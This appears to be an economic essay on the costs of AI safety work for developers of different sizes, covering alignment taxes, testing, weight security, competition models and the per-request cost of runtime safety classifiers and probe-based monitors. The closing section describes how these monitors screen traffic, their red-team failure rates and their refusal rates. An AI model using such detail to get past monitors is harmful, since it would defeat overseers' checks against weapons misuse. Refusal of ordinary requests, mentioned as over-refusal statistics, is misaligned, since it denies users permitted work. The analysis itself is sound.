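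Research costs include computing power as well as salaries. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion. Roughly $500 million of that went to the training runs that produced its released models, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over comparable twelve-month periods. Final training runs accounted for an estimated 23% of the total at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, with wide margins of error.

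Safety research probably follows the same pattern, with many experiments behind each method that a company uses. A developer can skip some of them by learning from others' published results. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in capability research, where a company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments for each final training run. MiniMax's figures fitted that expectation and Z.ai's did not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

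Tools for researchers can also add to the cost. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If safety researchers work the same way, a safety team could become much more expensive even if neither its size nor the number of users changed.

For the cost of aligning a single model, the best-known figure is still Leike's old guess for InstructGPT, 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists seven main steps in the work:

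1. collecting prompts;
2. collecting good answers written by people;
3. training the model on those answers;
4. collecting people's comparisons of different answers;
5. training a reward model, which predicts those preferences;
6. training the main model further to score well with the reward model;
7. having people evaluate the result.

OpenAI also had to write the software for this process and hire and manage the people who supplied the data. Little of this work depends on the model's size, so the percentage applies less well to models other than GPT-3. If the same kind of work cost a developer $10 million, it would add 2% to OpenAI's spending on final training runs in 2024, but about 31% to MiniMax's and 38% to Z.ai's, based on Denain and Wu's estimates.

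The result depends as much on which spending the percentage is applied to as on which company is chosen. Five to 20% of OpenAI's spending on final training runs would be $25–100 million, while the same percentages of all its research computing would be $250 million to $1 billion. Leike's figure is a guess about a model that OpenAI released years ago. It describes that early project better than it predicts current budgets, partly because it excludes the later costs of testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting the weights.

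Testing can be expensive for a small developer with a capable model, such as Z.ai. When Epoch AI compared open-weight models (those whose trained files anyone can download) in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best at cybersecurity. It scored as high as the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier. Z.ai may therefore have to test for many of the dangerous abilities that Anthropic was testing for half a year before, with a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue.

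Testing costs also depend on the number of releases. Anthropic released two models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, in September 2026. MiniMax released M3 in the first half of 2026 and H3, a video-generation model, soon afterwards. If thorough testing cost $2 million per model, testing two models would take 3.4% of MiniMax's half-year revenue but only 0.02% of Anthropic's. MiniMax (2026) reports research and development expenses of $296.9 million in the Chinese version of its half-year results. The tests would take 1.3% of that amount, and the full safety programme would take 8.4%.

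### Security and audits

Protecting model weights from theft costs more with every additional site, and Anthropic has many suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware, it has agreements for computing capacity with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, and for equipment from Broadcom and AMD. It runs its models on four families of chips. Each new supplier may bring different buildings, staff and software, and Anthropic has to make sure that none of them lets a thief reach the weights.

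Smaller developers need fewer copies of their weights. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research and development computing, and Z.ai relies mainly on outside suppliers. If securing the weights cost $10 million a year per supplier, Anthropic would pay $60 million for six suppliers, and a developer with one would pay $10 million. Based on revenue in the first half of 2026, the cost would be about 0.2% of revenue for Anthropic and 4.3% for MiniMax, if MiniMax had only one supplier. As a developer grows, its total weight security costs rise, but much more slowly than its revenue.

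Some of the work does not depend on the number of suppliers. A company needs someone to design its access controls, watch for intruders and investigate suspicious employees whether it has one data centre or twenty. A small developer can rent part of this protection from its cloud provider. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as MiniMax did with H3, it no longer has to protect those files from theft.

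Part of the cost of an audit is also fixed, because the auditors must learn how a company works before they can judge it. They need access to its models and records, and its engineers must answer their questions. If two engineers spend a month helping the auditors, a company with thirty engineers loses almost 7% of its engineering time that month, while a company with three thousand loses less than 0.1%. The larger company probably has more systems to inspect, but it would need a hundred times as much inspection for the burden to be equal.

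Tsoy's model of safety investment includes an audit but assigns its administrative cost to the regulator, so it can't show how an audit fee would affect developers of different sizes. It does include what a developer must spend to pass. If a regulator requires a minimum amount of safety training, the developer pays the same for that training however much customers use its AI, while its revenue grows with the market. A high enough minimum forces the developer to leave the market, and a lower minimum is enough in a smaller market. Many rules, however, exempt the smallest developers from audits.

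### How much safety a larger market pays for

The calculations so far hold the size of the safety programme constant. A company with more customers may want a larger programme, because each kind of accident it learns to prevent would otherwise happen more often. Tsoy calculates how much larger the programme would be.

Each company that builds products on the provider's AI chooses the amount of safety-training data, k, that minimises the sum of its accident costs and its data costs:

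A × b/k^β + λk

Here λ is the price of a unit of data, while b and β describe the reducible accident costs, as before. A is how much profit the company loses for each unit that its cost of production rises, and it grows in proportion to the size of the market, M. The best amount of data is where one more unit saves exactly as much as it costs:

βbA/k^(β+1) = λ, so k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Since A is proportional to M, k grows in proportion to M^(1/(1+β)). If β is 1, doubling the market raises each company's investment by the square root of 2, or 41%. Because its sales double, its spending per unit falls by 29%, and so do its accident costs per unit. In a market a hundred times as large, the company would spend ten times as much in total and a tenth as much per unit.

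When companies can choose how much safety research to buy, it is neither a strictly fixed cost nor a per-unit cost. Customers in a larger market get a safer product for less safety spending per unit. A large company uses some of the advantage of its size to make its product safer, so its accounts can understate how much it gains from its size.

The formula describes the companies that use the AI, and the provider's investment follows a different rule. General safety data from the provider is less useful to a travel agency, for example, than data from the agency's own customers. In Tsoy's model, n units of the provider's data are as useful to the agency as n^ρ units of its own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 1/2, replacing 100 specific examples takes 10,000 general ones.

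In a small market, the companies leave safety training to the provider, whose investment grows with market size M as M^(1/(1+ρβ)). With β at 1 and ρ at 1/2, doubling the market raises the provider's investment by 59% and lowers its spending per unit by 21%. Once the market is large enough, the companies start buying their own data. From then on, more data from the provider only saves them from buying some themselves. That saving depends on the price of data and the number of companies, not on how much each company sells, so the provider's investment stops growing with M. Its safety spending is then strictly a fixed cost, and doubling the market halves it per unit. The product still gets safer as the market grows, because the companies keep adding data.

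All the companies in the model are identical, so M is the size of the market they share. The result compares companies in a large market with companies in a small one, and applying it to Anthropic and MiniMax, which compete with each other, goes beyond what Tsoy proved. The model also has only one AI provider. It covers only everyday errors, so a company that invested the right amount against bad chatbot advice could still invest far too little against a disaster whose victims are not its customers.

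### Researchers and chips have other uses

On paper, Anthropic could easily absorb the $50 million programme, which would have taken about 1.5% of the $1.62 billion in adjusted operating income that Financial Express reports for the first half of 2026. The 10% filter would have taken about 15% of it.

But the money spent on a programme can understate what a company gives up for it. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and its customers want more than it can supply. Anthropic could therefore have used the chips that run safety experiments to serve paying customers instead. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in $6.84 of revenue, compared with $1.14 a year earlier. If the safety programme were entirely computing, it could have displaced $171 million of sales over six months,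 almost seven times its recorded cost.

At MiniMax, which earned about $1.22 for each dollar of direct costs, $25 million of computing would displace about $30 million of sales. The same experiment would displace more sales at Anthropic, because it earns more for each dollar of direct costs. The displaced sales would equal 1% of Anthropic's revenue and 26% of MiniMax's. Anthropic's relative burden is still much smaller, but its advantage is about 25-fold instead of 140-fold.

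Even these figures probably overstate the lost sales, since the customers Anthropic turns away might pay less than its average customer. The company also puts at least two-thirds of its computing into training, research and internal use, so a safety experiment more often displaces another experiment than a paying customer. The company then gives up the improvement that the other experiment would have made to its next model, a loss that doesn't appear on an income statement. A company that expects to lose its customers if its next model is mediocre may consider that loss very serious, however much cash it has.

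People are scarce in the same way. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over twelve months, according to Mint, up from $1.4 million a year before. Its revenue implies a workforce of roughly 5,300, so moving 150 engineers from product development to safety would reassign almost 3% of its staff. At the company's average, those 150 people account for nearly $1 billion of revenue, many times their likely salaries. An average is a poor guide to what any particular engineer contributes, and most of the revenue would surely continue without these 150. Still, when salaries are equal, a manager who has to choose between two teams will compare what each could achieve.

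A small developer faces the same choice with fewer people. If only three of its engineers know how to train large models, assigning one to safety takes away a third of its capacity to improve the product. It may not be able to hire another even if investors provide the money, because larger companies compete for the same candidates.

Some safety work has no such trade-off. The researchers who aligned InstructGPT also made a product that customers preferred. The provider in Tsoy's model can charge more for a safer AI because its customers suffer fewer accidents. The trade-off is sharpest for work that protects third parties, such as testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, which makes no difference to the typical customer.

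### Being able to pay is not a reason to pay

A low cost per unit makes safety affordable, but a company still needs a reason to spend the money. The 2025 International AI Safety Report argues that high fixed costs combined with low marginal costs discourage investment in safety. The same cost structure helps a large developer spread its research costs.

A developer spends most of its money before it serves any customers. If serving another customer is cheap, nearly all of that customer's payment goes towards recovering the initial spending, so the developer has a strong incentive to win customers quickly and little to gain from caution. Anthropic's gross margin was 12% in the first half of 2025, so an extra $100 of sales left $12 to cover other expenses. A year later it left $85, or about $66 after payments to sales partners and marketing. The incentive to win customers thus became several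 times stronger while the fixed safety programme became trivially cheap.

Companies have a stronger incentive to cut testing that delays a release than research that continues in the background. A company can gain many customers by releasing a model a month earlier. It gains almost none by dismissing a safety team that costs 0.1% of revenue, unless it can put the same people and chips to better use.

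A provider may also invest too little because others receive much of the benefit. In Tsoy's model, the provider and its customers bargain over the gains from a safer AI. If the provider charges subscription fees and gets half of the gains, ρ is 1/2, and the customers also buy data, the provider buys only a quarter of the data that would maximise their joint profit. Having more cash would not change this, because the provider has already spent as much as is profitable. The customers in this case make up the shortfall, at a higher total cost, but there may be no one to do so when the harm falls on the public.

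Companies also have motives other than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. These arrangements allow Anthropic to spend more on safety than would be profitable, but the duty to balance interests does not specify how much. The Indian Express reports that the company delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, which shows that it will sometimes accept a cost larger than a few salaries.

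Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, yet he reads its prospectus as playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. By his account, the company will accept outside evaluators who work inside it whatever its rivals do, but won't slow down alone. Evaluators are mostly a fixed cost, and a small one for a company with revenue of $16.8 billion in a single quarter, while slowing down could cost it a share of all its sales.

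## What a per-unit cost does to a developer whose rivals do not pay it

A fixed safety cost doesn't change a developer's most profitable price, because the cost is the same at every price. Suppose a developer charges 2 cents per request, pays 1 cent for inference and serves 100 million requests a year, which leaves $1 million before other costs. If it would lose 10 million requests for every 0.1 cents it added to the price, and gain 10 million for every 0.1 cents it took off, 2 cents is its most profitable price. Hiring a safety team for $1 million a year would reduce its profit to zero, but 2 cents would still be its best price. At 2.2 cents it would serve 80 million requests, earn $960,000 before paying the team, and lose $40,000 after paying it.

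A filter that costs 0.1 cents per request does give the developer a reason to raise its price, because each request it gives up now saves 1.1 cents instead of 1 cent. The most profitable price rises to 2.05 cents, at which the developer serves 95 million requests, 5% fewer than before. The price increase recovers half of the filter's cost per request from customers.

A fixed cost affects the market more slowly, by keeping some companies out and forcing others to close. A founder who expects to have $1 million a year left after paying for inference won't enter a market where safety research costs $1.5 million, unless investors will cover the difference until sales grow. A company already in the market may keep its prices unchanged until its funding runs out, and then close. Prices rise only once the remaining companies have fewer rivals.

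### Two developers in competition

This developer had no rivals. Economists often analyse competition between a few firms with the Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to sell and prices adjust until customers buy it all. The model suits AI reasonably well, because developers order computing capacity long before they use it. Tsoy uses a version for products that are similar but not identical. His firms build on another company's AI, but the formula is a standard one and works equally well for the developers themselves. Firm i sells each customer:

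q_i = [2 − γ − (2 + γ(m − 2))c_i + γ × (sum of the other firms' unit costs)] / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))]

- q_i is the quantity firm i sells per customer.
- c_i is firm i's cost of producing one unit, on a scale where 1 is the price at which nobody buys.
- m is the number of firms.
- γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, measures how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's. Near 0 the products hardly compete, and near 1 they are almost interchangeable.

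The firm's profit before fixed costs is M × q_i², where M is the number of customers in the market.

With two firms, the formula follows from a simple demand rule. Firm 1's price is 1 − q_1 − γq_2, so it falls when either firm sells more, but the rival's sales matter less if the products differ. Firm 1 chooses q_1 to maximise its profit, M × q_1 × (1 − q_1 − γq_2 − c_1). The best choice satisfies 1 − 2q_1 − γq_2 − c_1 = 0, and firm 2 has a matching equation. Solving the two together gives:

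q_1 = (2 − γ − 2c_1 + γc_2) / (4 − γ²)

Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9 and both firms have a unit cost of 0.5. Each firm sells 0.172 units per customer at a price of 0.672, which leaves a gross margin of 26%.

If firm 1 alone adds a filter that raises its unit cost by 10%, to 0.55, its sales fall by 18%. Its profit falls by 33%, because it sells fewer units and earns less on each. The rival's sales rise by 8% and its profit by 17%, and firm 1's share of output drops from 50% to 43%. If both firms add the filter, each sells 10% less and makes 19% less profit, but their shares stay equal.

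When only firm 1 pays the cost, its lost sales also matter for safety, because some of those requests go to the rival, which doesn't filter them. For every 100 requests firm 1 loses, 45 go to the rival and customers stop making the other 55. With γ at 0.3, only 15 go to the rival.

### Why a bigger market does not help

The number of customers, M, doesn't change these percentages. It multiplies the firm's whole profit, so it doesn't affect which quantity is most profitable. With a thousand times as many customers, the only firm paying the cost would still lose a third of its profit and produce 43% of output.

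The percentages vary with the type of market. The table shows what happens when one firm's unit cost rises by 10% and its rivals' costs stay the same. The last column is the pass-through, the share of the added cost that the firm recovers through a higher price.

| Market | Gross margin before | Payer's profit | Each rival's profit | Payer's share of output | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
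| Two firms, γ = 0.9, unit cost 0.5 | 26% | −33% | +17% | 50% to 43% | 37% |
| Less similar products (γ = 0.3) | 30% | −22% | +4% | 50% to 46% | 49% |
| Lower unit cost (0.2) | 58% | −9% | +4% | 50% to 48% | 37% |
| Five firms instead of two | 15% | −67% | +17% | 20% to 12% | 24% |

In these examples, a low unit cost best protects the developer that pays for safety, because 10% of a small cost is a small amount. A distinctive product also helps, because fewer customers see the rival's as a substitute. Additional rivals make the loss much worse. With five firms in the market, the one paying for safety loses two-thirds of its profit.

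The two firms are the same size before the cost rises, so M describes the market and not a firm's place in it. For one firm to be larger, the model must include a reason why it sells more. Suppose the first firm's unit cost is 0.4 and the second's is 0.5, with γ at 0.9. The first then has 62% of output. If it alone pays for a filter that adds 10% to its unit cost, its profit falls by 20%. If the smaller firm alone paid for a filter that added 10% to its own unit cost, its profit would fall by 39%. The larger firm loses a smaller share of its profit because of the cost advantage that made it larger, but someone who looked only at the firms' sizes could easily conclude that volume had protected it.

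Whether a firm survives a per-unit cost can still depend on its volume. Suppose a firm earns $60 million before fixed costs of $50 million. If the per-unit cost takes a third of those earnings, the remaining $40 million no longer covers the fixed costs, and the firm has to close or find new investors. A firm in a market ten times as large would lose the same fraction, but its earnings would fall from $600 million to $400 million, which still covers the same $50 million in fixed costs.

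The developer's closure would raise prices more than the filter did. In the two-firm example, the price rises by about 5% if both firms pay for the filter. If one firm leaves, the other charges about 12% more than before and earns more than twice as much.

### Who pays in the end

A firm that is alone in paying a per-unit cost recovers little of it from customers, because many would switch rather than pay more. In the main example, the firm raises its price by 37% of the added cost and absorbs the rest. Its rival has no new cost but raises its price by 28% of the firm's added cost, because demand for the rival's product has grown.

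When both firms pay, customers cannot switch to a cheaper rival, and the pass-through rises to 66%. The gap is wider with five firms, where a firm that pays alone recovers 24% of the cost and firms that all pay recover 82%. More competition therefore makes it harder for a firm to afford a safety measure alone, but easier to pass the cost on to customers when every firm has to pay.

The same figures show why a company might refuse to act alone but welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, as Anthropic does with slowing down. If each firm earns a profit of 100 without filters, a lone payer earns 67 and its rival 117, and if both pay, each earns 81. On profit alone, neither would want the rule. But if each filter also prevents accidents that would damage the whole industry, and each firm values that at 12, both firms are better off with two filters, at 105 each. Even then, a firm that starts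 alone gets 79, and once both are paying, either could get 129 by dropping its own filter while the other kept paying.

How quickly real developers pass on their costs depends on how often they change prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models through one connection. Closed models, which only their developer and its partners can offer, changed price in 1.8% of the weeks observed, and most kept their launch price the whole time they were available. So a developer that adds a filter to an existing model will probably pay for it out of its margin until the next release.

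A price cut at the next release may hide the increase completely. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency, according to Tom's Hardware. At Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026, a new 10% overhead would cost about 1.5% of revenue. Anthropic could have recovered that by cutting the cost per task by about 39% instead of 40%, and few customers would have noticed.

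### OpenAI's margin in the GPT-5 period

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in revenue and spent about $4 billion on inference while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion. A 10% overhead on all inference would have cost about $400 million, a fifth of that profit.

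The estimate relies on press reports of OpenAI's finances. Sevilla and colleagues put the gross margin at about 30%, with a range of 25% to 45%. The overhead would take 30% of gross profit at a 25% margin and 12% at a 45% margin. Staff, marketing and administration used up most of the remaining gross profit before research, so an extra $400 million in costs could have turned a small operating profit into a loss.

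With prices and sales held constant, a 10% overhead takes this share of a developer's gross profit:

Share taken = 10% × (1 − gross margin) / gross margin

| Developer and period | Revenue | Gross margin | Share of gross profit taken by a 10% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | 12% | 73% |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $0.12 billion | 18% | at most 46% |
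| OpenAI, August to December 2025 | $6 billion | about 30% | about 20% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 85% | 1.7% |

OpenAI had close to a billion users in late 2025, far more than Anthropic had customers a year later, but the same overhead would have been about twelve times as heavy for OpenAI. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI's inference figure includes free users and Anthropic's doesn't. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. Adding that amount to Anthropic's serving costs raises the last figure in the table only to 2.3%.

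These calculations leave out how customers and rivals would react. In the two-firm example, the same method gives a loss of 29% of profit, whereas a firm loses 33% if it alone pays and 19% if both pay. OpenAI's loss could similarly be more than a fifth if its rivals did not pay, and less if they all did.

Free users explain much of OpenAI's thin margin. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that they account for 40–50% of inference spending, or $1.6–2 billion of the $4 billion. Filtering their requests would cost $160–200 million, and OpenAI can't recover that by raising their prices because they pay nothing. To recover the whole $400 million from paying customers, OpenAI would have to raise its prices by almost 7%, assuming none of them left. A rival with the same paying customers and no free users would have to raise its prices by only 3–4%.

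OpenAI could limit free use, or earn money from free users in other ways. It has begun showing ads to some of them, which Sevilla and colleagues estimate could bring in $2–15 billion a year without any growth in users. Free use also attracts future subscribers, but OpenAI pays to run the filter on every free request immediately, and most free users may never subscribe.

Anthropic's protection may not last either. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has warned its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. The site estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will average about $103 billion a year once all the capacity is in place. In mid-2026 the company's annualized revenue was less than half that. If the margin fell to 50%, a 10% overhead would take 10% of gross profit instead of 1.7%.

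### Would a 10% tax be prohibitive?

Leike assumes close competition when he claims that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he imagines companies that all start with about equally capable models, so a developer that needs 10% more computation to make up for lost performance is 10% more expensive than its competitors. He thought the danger was greatest for models sold through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model, because those customers can switch most easily.

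In the two-firm example, a developer that pays the per-unit cost while its rival does not raises its price by less than 3%, since it absorbs most of the cost. It still loses 18% of its sales and a third of its profit. Whether that is prohibitive depends on how much profit it had to begin with.

Leike wrote when ChatGPT was new. Economists have since measured how customers respond to price, usually as an elasticity, the percentage change in the amount bought when the price rises by 1%. The estimate that best matches Leike's assumption comes from open-weight models, because many companies host identical copies at different prices. Demirer and colleagues compared these hosts from day to day and found an elasticity of about −1.1, so a host that charged 10% more for the same model handled about 10% fewer tokens.

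That is a surprisingly weak response for identical models. It may even overstate how much customers care about price, because OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests and takes price into account. But Demirer and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price, and daily data miss customers who take months to switch.

Estimates for different models are no higher. Lisk (2026) found an elasticity of −0.78 for groups of models from the same provider, or −1.10 under another assumption about the number of potential buyers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2026) found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5–0.7% more. This last figure is weak evidence about a safety overhead, because customers who pay more for a model are usually buying better quality. Aubakirova works for a16z, a venture capital firm.

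The illustrative γ of 0.9 assumes that customers are far more sensitive to price. At that value, a firm that raised its price by 1% while its rival did not would lose about 20% of its sales. Even at 0.3, it would lose 3.6%. Judging by the measured elasticities alone, an overhead would do much less harm to a developer that was the only one paying it than the Cournot example suggests.

These estimates of price elasticity can't fully explain how companies set prices, because companies that believed them would charge more. With an elasticity of −1.1, the most profitable price leaves a gross margin of about 91%. With −0.78, every price increase raises profit. Companies with thinner margins than that probably expect customers to respond more strongly over time, or are keeping prices low to grow. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* favours growth as the explanation, since the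 large developers charge software companies a simple price per token without volume discounts. If so, a developer could raise its price to cover a filter, but it would grow more slowly.

Buyers of closed models also pay far more than they would for open ones. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at about six times the average price of open models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models are about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same scores on capability tests. Customers who turn down a discount that large are unlikely to switch to an open model over a 10% overhead. They might still switch to another closed model of similar quality, so a developer that filters when its rivals don't should worry most about competitors selling those models.

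Customers often try other suppliers but less often move their main work to them. On Microsoft's cloud service Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave over 90% of their use to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later. That share was unusually high, but most had stopped, and some of them presumably moved to newer Claude models. Customers can compare prices again with each new generation of models, so a developer with a higher per-unit cost could lose few sales in a month but many over two years.

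Pressure on prices increased in 2026. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* cites data from the expense-management company Ramp showing that more businesses than ever regularly switch between providers. Companies also use routers, software that sends each task to the cheapest model able to do it. A router can react to price differences too small to be worth a manager's time. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that efforts to control costs could slow the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. Higgins's *Downward momentum on AI prices could be coming* reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 at prices below Anthropic's in November 2026, in the same week as Anthropic's stock market flotation.

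In a survey by Cloudera, a data company that sells tools for moving AI workloads, 45% of organisations said they had moved such workloads because of unstable costs. ITPro's *AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (2026) reports the survey alongside an index of what customers pay per million tokens, which fell from over $2 in June to $0.95 in late October. At that rate, the fall would cancel out a 10% price increase in less than a month. Falling prices help customers afford a safer product, but they don't help a developer that alone pays for safety to compete if its rivals' prices are falling just as fast.

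Some businesses limit what their employees can spend on AI. Apple is reducing its daily limit per employee from $300 to $200, according to Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs*. An employee who always reaches the limit will buy 9% fewer tokens if the price rises by 10%, and the developer's revenue will stay the same. The developer loses money only if the employee moves some of the work to a cheaper model.

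Independent software developers switch models more readily than large companies do. The market-data firm YipitData observed rapid shifts to cheaper models on OpenRouter in early 2026, while large companies continued to prefer the most capable ones. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told IT Brew that businesses keep buying the best models because those models are becoming so much cheaper. Leike's warning therefore applies best to a developer that sells interchangeable models to programmers at a thin margin, and least to one that sells a leading model to large companies.

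A shortage of computing power also reduces the careful developer's disadvantage. An executive quoted by Higgins described the industry as limited by supply, not demand. If rivals' chips are all in use, a customer who leaves the careful developer may not find another with spare capacity. That protection ends when the new data centres open.

Rivals can also attract customers by leaving out a safety measure that isn't expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to models that customers liked less than OpenAI's, but he also mentions the rules on keeping customer data that came with Anthropic's most capable models. Storing the data costs little, but customers disliked Anthropic holding their records, and a lower price might not have changed their minds.

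### When safety improves the product

Some customers will pay for safety because accidents cost them money. Suppose a filter adds 0.1 cents to the price of a request and prevents one $20 mistake in every 10,000 requests. The filter saves the customer an average of 0.2 cents per request, twice what it costs. A travel agency whose chatbot gives legal advice should want this filter, even if a competing AI provider is slightly cheaper. Aubakirova and colleagues observed that users accept higher prices for models they trust, though their data can't show whether users trust the models' safety or their answers.

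A safety measure can even improve a product so much that a developer who leaves it out is at a disadvantage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, had this effect, and it is the main example in the 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax*. Every leading developer has adopted RLHF, including some with little interest in alignment, because it makes answers more useful as well as less toxic.

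The essay quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that this training improved large models but reduced the capabilities of those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. If the pattern still holds, a company that sells only small models may lose capabilities when it applies this training, while its larger rivals do not. The loss would depend on the size of the model, though, so a small company with a large model would also avoid it.

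One reader of the essay objected that the safety part of RLHF still has a cost compared with training for helpfulness alone. The people who compare answers reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, but a developer could ask them to reward only helpfulness. The resulting model would probably be at least as capable, and it would refuse fewer requests. The essay's defenders replied that some techniques can't be split this way, because the same change makes a model both safer and more capable.

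The objection seems right when applied to competition between developers. A rival can copy the part of RLHF that makes a model helpful and leave out the rest, so the relevant comparison is with the best product a careless company could sell, not with a base model such as GPT-3.

Another reader preferred to leave out negative taxes, meaning safety methods that more than pay for themselves. Companies adopt profitable methods anyway, so these don't put anyone at a disadvantage for long. The methods that remain a handicap mostly protect third parties, so customers have little reason to pay for them.

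## Runtime filtering and monitoring: what they cost per request

Filters that block instructions for chemical or biological weapons mostly protect third parties, and developers pay to run them on every request. Anthropic put the extra computation for its filters at 23.7% in early 2025 and, a year later, at about 1%. A developer could lose most of its profit if it alone bore the earlier cost, but the later one would hardly matter.

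### Where the computation goes

A filter reads the user's request, checks the answer as the model writes it, and may send doubtful cases to a stronger classifier. The cost of reading a request depends on its length, including any attached documents and earlier conversation. Cunningham and colleagues' study of cheap monitors focused on this step because input makes up the vast majority of the tokens that models process. A separate classifier has to read all of that text, even though the main model reads it too.

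Checking the answer is more awkward, because users see it appear word by word. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a classifier that scores the answer after every token. The score predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. The classifier stores its calculations for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to reread the answer from the start each time.

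Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic first built a prototype with classifiers as large as the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and was expensive to run. For the next version, they trained the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote a longer list of permitted topics and adjusted the thresholds. In tests of this version, the success rate of attempts to extract information about chemical weapons fell from 86% to less than 5%.

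Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% overhead for this second version by applying assumed costs per token to a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They also assumed efficient software that stores long instructions instead of reprocessing them for every request. A developer with less efficient software would pay more for the same filter.

The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's research announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that the increase was not statistically significant.

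### From 23.7% to about 1%

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four successive systems. The table shows computation relative to the older design, which uses separate classifiers for requests and answers and is set at 100. A serious weakness is a method that got harmful answers to more than five of the testers' target questions.

| System | Relative computation | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Production traffic refused |
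|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

With the first change to filtering, Anthropic accepted 50% more computation in return for half as many serious weaknesses. The older system used a small model to check answers without looking at the request. The exchange classifier uses a larger model to read each answer together with the request, which makes disguised content easier to recognise.

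The cascade then cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. A first classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a second one that costs three times as much. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per request, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, of which the first classifier accounts for about 77%. The first classifier can be fairly inaccurate because a false alarm leads only to a closer check, not a refusal.

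This arithmetic gives a 2.3-fold saving, not a 5.4-fold one. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second classifier alone, which has a newer underlying model and more efficient software. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. More than half of the improvement therefore came from ordinary engineering, which a developer might have done anyway to make its main product cheaper.

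In the production system, a probe replaces the first classifier. The probe reads activations that the main model has already computed, so it removes almost all of the first classifier's computation, which was 77% of the cascade's total. Relative computation falls from 27.8 to about 6.4. The probe also passes on only 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which reduces the figure to 3.5. The second classifier accounts for almost all the remaining computation, so reducing it further would require escalating less traffic or using a second stage that needs less computation.

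Protection also improved, because the probe and the second classifier tend to make different mistakes. For each escalated exchange, the system combines their scores, giving the probe slightly more weight.

If the older design had an overhead of 23.7%, 3.5% of that would be about 0.8% of inference. The two papers didn't use exactly the same older system, but the result is close to the overhead of roughly 1% that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports.

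The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the 0.38% comes from those 19 conversations and the 0.05% from a shadow deployment, in which the new system ran on a month of production traffic without affecting what users saw. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for the older design, which makes the drop about a third. The production system also refuses more traffic than the cascade it replaced.

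### Why the percentage depends on the model

A filter's overhead is its computation divided by that of the model it guards, so it falls if the filter needs less computation or the model needs more. As a rough rule, a model performs two operations per token for each of its parameters, the numbers set during training. Cunningham and colleagues apply this rule to Google's Gemma 3 models. The 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion operations per token, and by the same rule the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 54 billion. If the smaller model filters every token that the larger one handles, it adds 8/54, or about 15%, to the larger model's computation.

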